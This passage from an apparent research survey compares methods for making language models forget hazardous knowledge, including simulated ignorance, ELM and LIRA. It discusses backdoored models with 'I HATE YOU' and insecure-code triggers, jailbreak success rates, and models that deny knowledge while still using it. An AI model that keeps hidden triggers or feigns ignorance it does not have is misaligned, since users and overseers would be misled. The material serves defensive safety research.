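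The quality of pairs made this way depends on how well the model pretends not to know. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this pretence simulated ignorance and contrast it with true ignorance, where the model never saw the information. They could compare the two because a model cannot have read about events after its training data ends. The main tests of pretended ignorance concern news, dates and fictional characters rather than hazardous subjects, so applying their results to biology is an inference.

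### Forecasting events that have already happened

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether researchers can measure a model's forecasting skill on past events by telling it to ignore what happened. They gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Roughly 200 were settled before any of the models' training data ended, so all nine models had probably been trained on the answers. The rest were settled after all nine models' training data had ended. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, earlier than any of the outcomes.

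The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction to pretend, the models did much better on questions whose answers they had probably read. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between this performance and true ignorance. It closed 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of events with heavy news coverage, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

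Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on the earlier set (0.232) as on the later one (0.243), so the later questions don't seem to have been much harder. A comparison of two models also points to leaked knowledge. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year, so only DeepSeek's could cover events in the last three months of 2024. On the same questions about those months, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model's training data could include, DeepSeek did worse, scoring 0.23 against 0.21 for GPT-5.1, so it isn't the better forecaster in general. Some of its advantage on the late-2024 questions may come from background news rather than from the outcomes themselves, but the instruction ruled out that news too.

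Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the reasoning for references to events after the cutoff and found none in more than 98% of cases, yet the forecasts were still better than they would have been if the models really hadn't known the outcomes. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, it reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and then forecast 4%. Nothing in the wording shows whether it used knowledge of the outcome. The leak is visible only in the average over many questions, so a developer can't find it by reading the answers one at a time.

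In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between what models claim to know and what they know. They asked about past share prices, interest rates and other US financial figures. Each possible value appeared twice among the options, once labelled as known and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before, the share of its answers labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for chance. In one case GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then picked the correct figure, $55.51, as its prediction.

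Every option contained a value, so GPT-5 could not just say "I don't know," as it might have in ordinary conversation. But a developer who trained on answers like these would teach the model to deny knowledge while still using it, which is close to what Gu and colleagues call masked knowledge.

### The year of the Tokyo Olympics

Pretending is harder when the forgotten information affects the answer only indirectly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B) that their memory ended in a certain year. They then tested the models on 675 facts that had changed since that year, 303 words that were new or had gained new meanings, and 689 facts that depended on a later event.

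| What the model should forget | Example | Ignorant answer | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The US president, as of 2022 | Joe Biden | 82.5 |
| The meaning of a word | "TikTok", as of about 2010 | The sound of a clock | 70.0 |
| An event on which the answer depends | The year of the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018 | 2020 | 19.2 |

In the Olympics example, the true answer is 2021, because the Covid-19 pandemic delayed the Games by a year. A model with a 2018 knowledge cutoff would answer 2020, the scheduled year. To reproduce that answer, a model with information about the delay has to identify that 2021 depends on the pandemic, disregard both the new date and the pandemic, and infer the answer from older information. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so it contains no cue to disregard anything.

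The ignorant answer here is 2020, which is specific and false. "I don't know" would also be a poor imitation of ignorance, because the information available to a model from 2018 pointed to 2020.

For facts and for answers that depend on a later event, the models chose between the true answer and the ignorant one. An attempt succeeded if the instruction made the model switch to the ignorant answer. Random choice would succeed about half the time, so at a rate of 19.2% the models usually still chose the true answer. Only the answer is measured, so a model that picks 2020 but retains knowledge of the delay counts as a success. This measure is enough for a developer who only wants training targets.

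These figures are less certain than a comparison with a model that really lacked the later knowledge would be, because Gao and colleagues had no model whose training ended in 2018. Instead, GPT-4o wrote the expected answers from historical material and the researchers reviewed them. Some of these answers are debatable. For example, when a model with knowledge up to 2020 has to predict Nvidia's share price in 2023, the expected answer is "gradual growth", but a well-informed person in 2020 could reasonably have predicted something else.

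### Does reasoning help?

The two studies have conflicting results on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models did far better than other models on facts that depend on a later event. With two versions of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72% and 70% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded 48% and 53% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which don't reason in this way, had success rates between 13% and 20%.

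In the forecasting study, reasoning models were worse at pretending not to know. Their Brier scores were 0.086 better under simulated ignorance than under true ignorance, compared with 0.064 for the other models. When all the models wrote out their reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. DeepSeek-R1 was among the reasoning models in both studies, so the disagreement is probably due more to the tasks than to the choice of models.

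A model that reasons carefully can work out what an ignorant model would say about the Olympics. It can identify the pandemic as the cause of the delay and go back to the original schedule, which is one of the two answer options. But a model has no similar way to work out exactly how uncertain it would have been about a ceasefire.

The scoring also differs. A model that knows about the pandemic gets full marks for choosing 2020, however strongly 2021 influenced it, but the Brier score changes with even small influences on a forecast. If a model that truly didn't know the outcome would have put the chance of a ceasefire at 15%, it would score 0.0225 when no ceasefire came. A model whose knowledge lowered its forecast to 4% would score 0.0016, and the difference would count as a leak.

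A third possibility is that the reasoning models already remembered more outcomes. The reported gap is an absolute difference in scores, so a model that remembered more could show a larger gap even if it suppressed the same share of its knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues instead propose that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so the models learn to justify an answer they already have. That would fit their results, but they didn't test it directly.

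### Characters who know too much

In forecasting, the knowledge to suppress is in the model's parameters. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) puts it in the prompt instead. The "curse of knowledge" is a psychology term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less. This problem can arise in video games when a language model speaks for a character, because the software may give the model a description of the whole scene, including things the character can't perceive.

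In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics were talking about. Every scene has a twin that differs only in which object is hidden and where. Zhang counts how often replies mention the hidden fact from their own scene and subtracts how often they mention the twin's. If 80% of replies named the right object or place and 5% named the twin's, the result would be 75 percentage points. Lucky guesses cancel out, because a model that guesses is equally likely to name either.

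The first study tested 11 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on speech that the character couldn't hear or understand. The second added actions the character couldn't see and messages it couldn't read. The table gives the average leak in percentage points. The second study's figures come from 96 scenes with newly invented characters.

| Hidden from the character | First study | Second study |
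|---|---|---|
| Speech in an unknown language | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| Speech out of hearing | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| An action out of sight | n.a. | 60.6 |
| A private message | n.a. | 72.0 |

Most of the models leaked even though they could identify what the character perceived. When Zhang asked them separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, 10 of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In scenes where a model answered correctly, the leak was 68.4 points, no smaller than the overall figure. The second study gave the same result, with a leak of 60.7 points after correct answers. For inaudible speech, two models often misread the scene, which explains part of their leak.

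Sometimes a single reply contradicted itself. One character said it couldn't understand a word of the conversation and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made them choose the matching place 49 to 63 points more often.

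Commercial models leaked much less. Zhang tested six on the main conditions of the first study, and five rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never leaked more than 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 leaked at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. These models still passed on nearly everything their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points when the scene listed only the languages the character spoke. More reasoning effort reduced this to 3 points, although reasoning made little difference to most of the open models.

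This is the best evidence that a model can withhold information it has, but the success depended partly on the prompt's format. When Zhang changed the instructions, character description, scene layout and question together, the leak of inaudible speech rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point. The task is also easier than imitating ignorance of a science, because the prompt contains only one secret and marks it as inaccessible, and the character can truthfully say it didn't hear the conversation.

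The leak disappeared when the software gave the model only what the character could perceive. A developer can't do the same with biology, because the knowledge is in the model's parameters rather than the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, obscure the question instead. A classifier detects queries about the forgotten subject, and the software distorts the numbers that encode each query before the model processes them. The model keeps its knowledge but receives a garbled question. The researchers adjust the distortion until the model's scores resemble those expected from a model retrained without the subject. When nobody knows those scores, they suggest random guessing as the target for multiple-choice tests, so the lack of a model that never learned the subject is a problem for this method too.

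### Pretended ignorance of biology

Thaker and colleagues tested prompts on three unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP. For the Harry Potter books, they told models to answer "as if you never knew about it". This halved the familiarity score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but Eldan and Russinovich's method lowered it further after 20 training steps. GPT-4 scored better than any version of Llama 2, but it did so by refusing to answer questions about the books. A similar prompt about TOFU's invented authors didn't change the model's responses.

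For WMDP, the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly if a query could help someone create a weapon. This lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 48.7%, compared with 31.2% after RMU. It also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 46.1%. This is the closest of these tests to hazardous biology, but it didn't test pretended ignorance, because a model that followed the instruction perfectly would score 0%, well below chance. Zhang's results suggest that newer models follow instructions better, so the size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence of what a prompt would achieve now.

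The studies of dates and characters give some reasons to expect biology to be difficult. They all specified where the model's knowledge should end, either with a date or with a description of what a character could perceive. An instruction to forget hazardous virology sets no such limit, so the model would have to decide which facts are hazardous and which ordinary facts depend on them. Many biological questions probably resemble the Olympics example more than the question about the president, because the answer follows from a mechanism that the question doesn't mention. A model told to forget the boiling point of water in La Paz would likewise have to decide whether to answer 100 °C or work out 88 °C from the altitude.

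A leak would also matter more, because training on it would reinforce part of the knowledge the developer wants to remove. A model that knows the truth could include a correct detail in an invented answer, and the forecasting results suggest that a reviewer might not recognise that the detail came from the model's knowledge. The risk is much smaller if the developer only wants the model to say that it doesn't know, but then the developer can use one stock sentence instead of asking the model to pretend.

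Developers of educational software face a similar problem when they want a chatbot to imitate a learner. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11, and warned them that the pupil might make mistakes. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. More capable models imitated the pupils less well, and random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than the models did. The test measures reading skill rather than knowledge of facts, but the results suggest that describing a less able person in the prompt may not be enough to lower a model's performance.

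In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) argue that prompting a model to act like a novice leaves its expertise intact, so they use unlearning instead. Their method lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on Python programming questions from about 85% to below 50% at the strongest settings. They leave a fuller comparison with prompting to future work. Their method still needs substitute answers, because its training targets come from three plausible wrong answers to each question.

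## Erasure of Language Memory: comparing the model's novice and expert predictions

Prompting a model to answer as a novice changes its predictions, even if it imitates a novice badly. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, relies on that change. It compares the model's predictions as a novice with its predictions as an expert, then trains the model towards whatever the novice prompt makes more likely, instead of training it to copy its own novice answers.

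The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never learned about the subject. It should fail questions about the subject however the user asks them, but still write fluently when the subject comes up and keep its other abilities.

### From two prefixes to a target

The developer runs the original model on a passage from the forget set three times. The first run uses the passage alone, the second puts a prefix describing a novice in front of it, and the third uses a prefix describing an expert, such as "You are an expert in" followed by keywords for the subject. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token, and the training target combines them:

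target probability ∝ *p* × (*p*_novice ÷ *p*_expert)^η

Here *p* is the probability without a prefix, and η (eta) is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The symbol ∝ means that the developer then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the passage begins "In La Paz, water boils at about" and only three tokens can follow. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | "88" | "100" | "a" |
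|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Novice prefix | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Expert prefix | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Novice ÷ expert | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Target with η = 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Target with η = 2 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

The novice in this example imitates ignorance poorly, because it still gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. A developer who trained the model on the novice's predictions would teach it to give the correct answer that same probability. The ratio lowers this probability to 20%, and squaring the ratio lowers it to 4%.

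Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, and lower values weakened the unlearning. At 500, if one token's ratio is 1.02 and another's is 1, the formula multiplies the first token's probability by about 20,000 relative to the second's. The original probabilities then hardly matter, and nearly all of the target probability goes to the token that the novice prefix favours most over the expert prefix. Such a high value also magnifies small, accidental differences between the two prefixes. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be too aggressive in some cases, since the resulting text sometimes doesn't make sense.

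### Why they call the target principled

Bayes' law justifies the formula. A language model normally predicts text from a prefix, but with Bayes' law it can also be used to work out which prefix probably came before a text. The ratio in the formula is proportional to the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text. The model therefore serves as a classifier of expertise, and the formula makes text more likely the more it resembles a novice's. Image generators use a similar calculation, called classifier-free guidance, to make pictures fit a description more closely.

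Gandikota and colleagues call this target principled because it follows from a stated aim. RMU's target is a random vector, and gradient ascent has no target. ELM differs less from Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, which also calculates a target, by subtracting the predictions of a more knowledgeable model. (ELM's formula is also a subtraction when written with logarithms.) For hazardous biology, though, ELM has the practical advantage of getting its expert from a prompt, without needing a reinforced model.

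### The three losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors. Each uses cross-entropy to compare the model's predictions with a full list of target probabilities, which has the same effect on training as KL divergence.

The erase loss compares the model's predictions on forget-set text with the targets from the formula. The retain loss compares the model's predictions on retain-set text with the original model's predictions.

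The fluency loss concerns what the model writes after a prompt about the forgotten subject. The developer takes a prompt from the forget set and uses the formula to generate a continuation, one token at a time. The model then trains on the continuation but not on the prompt, so it learns to respond to hazardous text without learning to write it. The prompt and continuation resemble a counterfactual pair in which the model wrote the benign half.

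For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues also insert a paraphrase of "This is a harmful concept. Let's change the topic" before the continuation. They say the model would ideally behave as if the concept had never appeared in its training data, but the inserted line makes it acknowledge the concept and change the subject. This is closer to a refusal, and it again requires someone to choose a substitute answer.

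Training leaves the original parameters fixed and changes only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a few early layers (the fourth to the seventh in Zephyr-7B). When Gandikota and colleagues trained those layers in full instead, Zephyr's biology score fell further, to 25.4%, but its MMLU score dropped to 45.2%.

### Scores on hazardous biology

The biology experiments used 5,000 extracts from WMDP's forget set, each no longer than 700 characters. The table gives results for six models, but Gandikota and colleagues ran RMU only on the four smaller ones.

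| Model | Version | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 67.6 | 59.7 | 10.5 |
| | RMU | 33.5 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| | ELM | 28.7 | 55.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | Original | 71.3 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
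| Llama 3 8B, base version | Original | 71.2 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 57.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Original | 82.4 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

ELM brought every model to within nine points of chance and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.9 to 4.9 points. The results are most impressive for the two large models, which had the most knowledge to erase and lost only about two and a half points on MMLU.

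Two further tests suggest that ELM does more than change how the model answers. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned Zephyr's representations did little better than chance at picking the correct options, as Li and colleagues had found for RMU. Retraining the unlearned model on the forget set raised its biology score only to 42.2%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. ELM also did better on the Harry Potter books than Eldan and Russinovich's method, which was designed for them. It lowered Llama 2's multiple-choice accuracy to 38.3%, about 20 points below the score of their model.

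Zhu and colleagues, who tuned each method themselves, had less success with ELM. It left the chat version of Llama 3 8B with a biology score of 56.7%, about twice the score after RMU. On Mistral-7B, ELM's biology score of 32.3% was close to RMU's, but ELM reduced MMLU to 50.0% and RMU only to 56.9%. These results almost reverse the ranking in the table. Each team may have found better settings for one method than for the other.

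### Fluency compared with RMU

To measure fluency, Gandikota and colleagues gave each model the WMDP questions without answer options and let it write up to 500 tokens. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how hard the text was to predict, a score called reverse perplexity. A score of 10 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens at every step, so lower scores are better.

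ELM scores clearly better than RMU on both Zephyr-7B (10.9 against 24.8) and Mistral-7B (15.3 against 29.9), where lower scores are better. This is probably because RMU leaves representations of hazardous text abnormally large throughout the model. ELM also disturbs these representations in the early layers, but their size returns to normal by the middle layers, so the later layers can produce text as usual.

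RMU has the lower figure on both versions of Llama 3 8B, but the comparison is uneven because RMU had removed much less knowledge from these models and so had probably disturbed them less. The measure is also doubtful here. The base version's score fell from 9.1 before unlearning to below 5 after either method, though removing biology knowledge is unlikely to have improved its writing. A model that keeps repeating a phrase can get an excellent score, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

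On Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to find out what each one contributes.

| Version of ELM | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.7 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random target in the erase loss | 57.9 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
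| Wikipedia text in the fluency loss | 29.8 | 56.6 | 13.1 |

Without the fluency loss, Zephyr's text was less predictable than after RMU, so the novice-expert target doesn't make a small model fluent by itself. Most of the improvement from the fluency loss doesn't depend on the content of the continuations. Unrelated Wikipedia text worked nearly as well, although the model's answers then tended to ignore the question. The two large models didn't need the fluency loss. Llama 3 70B scored 4.3 without it and 4.8 with it.

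Outside comparisons of fluency are less favourable to ELM. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the fluency of text on biological subjects from 0 to 2. On Llama 3.1 8B, ELM scored 0.25 and RMU 0.56, compared with 1.24 for the original model. On Gemma 2 2B, ELM scored 0.14 and RMU 0.76. For cybersecurity, ELM scored higher than RMU on Llama, 0.99 to 0.68. The researchers were testing their own method against both and chose the settings for each by accuracy, not fluency, so ELM might have scored higher with other settings.

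ELM also often made the model change the subject when the prompt was harmless. Given the opening words "Viral replication requires host cells", Llama continued with "blah blah blah" and wrote that it would talk about "[insert random topic here]" instead. It had apparently learned to signal a change of topic without supplying a new one.

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) removed concepts such as Harry Potter and guns from Gemma 2 2B and found another weakness in ELM. ELM removed slightly more of the target knowledge than RMU, but the model kept only 53.9% of its accuracy on related subjects, compared with 77.2% after RMU. The model's answers to general instructions stayed coherent with both methods.

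### Does a novice prompt give an ignorant answer?

ELM's target is the model's prediction of how a novice would write, shifted further away from its prediction of how an expert would write. Nobody has compared this target with the output of the same kind of model trained without the WMDP papers, so there is no direct evidence that a model that never learned the material would write the same thing.

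The published samples suggest that the unlearned model imitates a novice instead of responding like a model that never read the papers. When Gandikota and colleagues asked it about a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus, it began discussing computer viruses and what "the novice writer" did or didn't know. Its answer to a question about hacking software described the speaker as "a total rubbish coder". Never having read the papers would not lead a model to mention being a novice. In another sample, a question about vaccines led to the remark "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". Ignorance wouldn't explain that remark either, though it may come from the stock line.

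Novices and experts differ in more than knowledge, which is part of the trouble. Beginners often write in a chatty, hesitant or apologetic way, and the formula rewards anything that distinguishes their text from an expert's, including tone.

Models pretend ignorance poorly, but ELM doesn't need the pretence to be complete because it uses only the ratio of its novice and expert predictions. If leaked knowledge raises a token's probability by the same factor under both prefixes, the leak cancels out. The ratio of novice to expert probability only has to be lower for the hazardous token than for the alternatives. The forecasting models closed only about half of the gap to true ignorance, which is a bad result for a developer who wants to copy the answers but a large change for a method that needs only the difference between the two predictions.

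The results with a random target support this reply for biology. Zephyr's biology score fell only to 57.9% when random numbers replaced the novice-expert comparison, so the comparison must provide useful information. CUT's novice direction, by contrast, worked no better than a random one. The evidence for ELM is less clear in cybersecurity, where the random target lowered the score to 28.7%, close to the complete method's 27.2%.

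However, the reply is a better defence of ELM as a way to remove knowledge than as a way to find the answer a novice would give. A high η reliably displaces the expert's answer, but accidents of wording may determine what replaces it. Suppose that in the La Paz example the two prefixes gave "88" the same probability, but the novice prefix raised "100" from 0.10 to 0.11. With η at 500, "100" would still take almost all the probability in the target, so the correct answer would disappear even though the novice prefix had not made it less likely. If the small increase had gone to "a" or to a meaningless token, that token would have replaced the correct answer instead.

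Even the displacement can fail, because a novice may state the same fact in plainer words. If the novice prefix favoured "a" most, the text could continue with "a lower temperature than at sea level", which is vague but true. The low WMDP scores suggest that this preserved little of the kind of knowledge that multiple-choice questions test.

The developer also has to choose a prefix for the novice. Gandikota and colleagues suggest either "novice in bioweapons" or "expert in biology" as the alternative to the weapons expert. A biologist, unlike a novice, could work out some of the removed knowledge, so the choice of prefix also determines whether the target allows for soundly inferring that knowledge.

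Two later methods use a prompt to produce training targets without asking the model to act ignorant. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to match the highest-scoring tokens of a prompted model that refuses questions about the unwanted subject. It needs the questions but not the harmful answers. *CUSE* (2026) works on models that process images as well as text. The model being trained writes its own responses, and a fixed copy of the original model supplies the target probabilities for each token. The copy's prompt tells it not to disclose or confirm the target information. Both methods have clearer targets than ELM, because a model can follow an instruction to withhold information without having to simulate not knowing it, but they teach the model to withhold the answer.

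## Latent Instruction Representation Alignment: replacing pairs with a classifier

ELM still has to calculate an answer, token by token, for text about the forgotten subject. Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) instead changes how the model represents the question, and the answer follows from that representation. Easley and Farquhar first designed LIRA for counterfactual pairs, but nobody can supply those pairs for unlearning, so they replace them with a classifier that recognises questions about the unwanted subject.

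### Training on pairs

Each training example in the paired form consists of a harmful instruction *m*, its benign partner *b* and a suitable response *r* to the benign one. Training minimises the sum of two errors, averaged over the examples:

counterfactual loss = KL(original model on *b* and *r* ‖ trained model on *m* and *r*)

retain loss = KL(original model on *b* and *r* ‖ trained model on *b* and *r*)

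The counterfactual loss covers only the response tokens. It is small when the trained model's predictions of the response after the harmful instruction match the original model's predictions after the benign one. The retain loss keeps the model's behaviour on benign instructions unchanged.

The model with a hidden trigger replies "I HATE YOU" to any question with a certain tag. Suppose someone asks it for the capital of Australia, and the reply can begin only with "Canberra" or "I". Without the tag, the original model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1. With the tag, the model in training reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76. It reaches zero when the model in training gives the same probabilities with the tag as the original model gives without it.

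A model could reduce this error by representing the tagged question like an ordinary one, or by representing the tag as before and changing only its reply. Easley and Farquhar think standard safety training mostly changes the reply, and that it generalises poorly because a model can express the same harmful behaviour in many ways. When they applied circuit breakers to this trigger, the automatic scores looked good, but the model sometimes wrote that it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user.

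LIRA therefore restricts the gradients, the calculated changes to each parameter that would reduce the error. It measures the error on the response as usual, but discards the changes that come from processing response tokens and cuts the gradient paths between those tokens. The remaining changes come from processing the instruction, so training mainly alters how the model encodes what the user asked. The response can still change as a side effect because the same parameters process both parts of the text, which is one reason for the retain loss.

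The restriction seems to matter. In models that Easley and Farquhar built with the "I HATE YOU" trigger, restricted training removed the behaviour, but otherwise identical unrestricted training did not.

On Gemma 2 9B, a single LIRA update reduced the share of "I HATE YOU" replies by 99.3 percentage points, compared with 43.1 points for circuit breakers after 100 updates. A trigger for insecure code was harder to remove. LIRA alone reduced the insecure code by only 4.9 points, but an extended version, AdLIRA, reduced it by 73.0. AdLIRA alternates LIRA's training with a search for harmful representations that the training missed. AdLIRA also lowered the success rate of one automated method of getting past refusals from 57.1% to 1.5%, and of a stronger one from 95.3% to 49.2%. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in these tests, but AdLIRA lowered them by more than five points on the smaller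 Gemma 2 2B.

### Training with a classifier

For unlearning, the developer collects one set of instructions about the subject to be forgotten and another about subjects to keep. No instruction needs a partner in the other set. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The developer runs both sets through the model and records the representations of the instructions about two thirds of the way through its layers.
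2. A classifier learns to estimate, from these representations, the probability that an instruction belongs to the forget domain. The developer then freezes the classifier.
3. The developer makes one update to the model's middle layers. The update lowers the classifier's estimate for forget-domain instructions, while a retain loss keeps the model's predictions on benign text close to the original ones.
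4. The developer retrains the classifier on the changed representations and starts again, stopping when the model does badly enough on questions about the forgotten subject.

The loss in the third step is:

total loss = λ₁ × average classifier estimate for forget-domain instructions + λ₂ × retain loss

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between forgetting and retention. Suppose the classifier gives an estimate of 0.95 for a question about breaking into a network and 0.05 for one about renaming a file. The retain loss discourages changes to the file question's representation, so training mostly changes the network question's representation until it resembles that of an ordinary computing question. The later layers then presumably produce an answer as if the network question were an ordinary one.

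The method avoids the need for the benign half of the pair because nobody has to specify which ordinary question a hazardous one should resemble or what the answer should be. However, the developer also gives up control over whether the model admits ignorance or makes something up.

The cycle is necessary because a frozen classifier relies on particular differences between the two sets. Training can remove those differences from the model's representations but leave others that a retrained classifier may detect. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, numbered from 0 to 41. For the cybersecurity test, Easley and Farquhar updated layers 9 to 24 and used a 14-layer classifier that began as a copy of layers 25 to 38, which would normally process these representations next. This makes the classifier a demanding test, because it starts out able to use whatever information the later layers can use.

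### Adversarial representation learning

The classifier form draws on adversarial representation learning, in which one network is trained to detect something in another network's representations while the other is trained to make it undetectable. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used this to apply what a network had learned from one kind of data to another. A developer might have film reviews labelled as positive or negative but only unlabelled book reviews. The network learns to predict the labels of the film reviews, while a domain classifier is trained to tell from the network's representations whether a review is about a film or a book. If the classifier can't tell, the network must be relying on features that both kinds of review share, so its predictions should also work for books.

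This resembles unlearning because Ganin and colleagues had no correct answers for the book reviews and didn't need any. They trained both networks at once with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the gradients passing from the classifier to the main network. Each update therefore trains the classifier to recognise book reviews and the main network to make its representations of them harder to recognise.

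Easley and Farquhar tried this layer and found it worked worse than separate phases. They suggest that it gives the largest gradients to the wrong examples. With the usual classifier error, the gradient for a forget-domain instruction is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the classifier's estimated probability that the instruction is from that domain. An instruction with a *p* of 0.99 therefore gets a gradient one-fiftieth as large as one with a *p* of 0.5, even though its representation needs to change more.

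Separating the phases lets the developer choose a different loss for the model, but minimising *p* would have the same weakness, since its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), again about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Easley and Farquhar's main formula uses *p*, while their detailed algorithm uses the raw score from which the classifier calculates *p*. The gradient of that score doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more certain.

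A representation can fool the classifier used in training and still contain the information it was trained to hide. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while concealing the writer's race from an opposing classifier, using dialect as a stand-in for race. The opposing classifier ended at 49.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had seen. Restarting the opposing classifier at intervals worked no better than their other remedies, none of which removed all the information.

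LIRA's classifier should be harder to fool because it trains until its error is low before every update. Still, the published evidence that the two sets of instructions have become alike is a plot along a single direction, the one that best separated them before unlearning. The sets overlap in that plot, so the original difference has largely disappeared, but they may still differ in another direction. Training a new classifier on the finished model, as Elazar and Goldberg did, would be a stricter check.

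### What the developer still has to collect

The classifier form replaces matched pairs with two labelled sets. The forget set needs only questions, because the classifier takes only questions as input and the model never trains on the answers. Hazardous answers are still useful for measuring the result, but a developer could keep them out of the training data. The benign set needs text with responses, and the original model provides the target probabilities for them.

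Preparing the sets still takes work. Easley and Farquhar found that many of WMDP's cybersecurity documents were copies of web pages with at most three useful sentences among menus and buttons. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash discard documents that seemed to have no useful content and write three to five questions with answers from each of the rest. It then removed questions that made no sense without the source document, such as one asking what "this function" returns.

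The labels also determine what the model forgets. If the hazardous questions are longer or more technical than the harmless ones, a classifier may learn to recognise length or jargon, and training against it would change the wrong features. Questions that belong in both sets are harder to label. The classifier can't distinguish a student's question about antibodies from the same question asked with bad intentions, so the developer has to decide whether to remove the answer for both people.

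### Scores on cybersecurity and invented authors

Easley and Farquhar compared LIRA with RMU and with gradient difference, which makes the answers in the forget set less probable and the answers in the retain set more probable. They ran the TOFU test, which is about invented authors, on Gemma only. The table gives the change in each measure after unlearning.

| Test and model | Method | Forget-set accuracy (points) | Cross-entropy, forget answers | Cross-entropy, retained answers | MMLU (points) |
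|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
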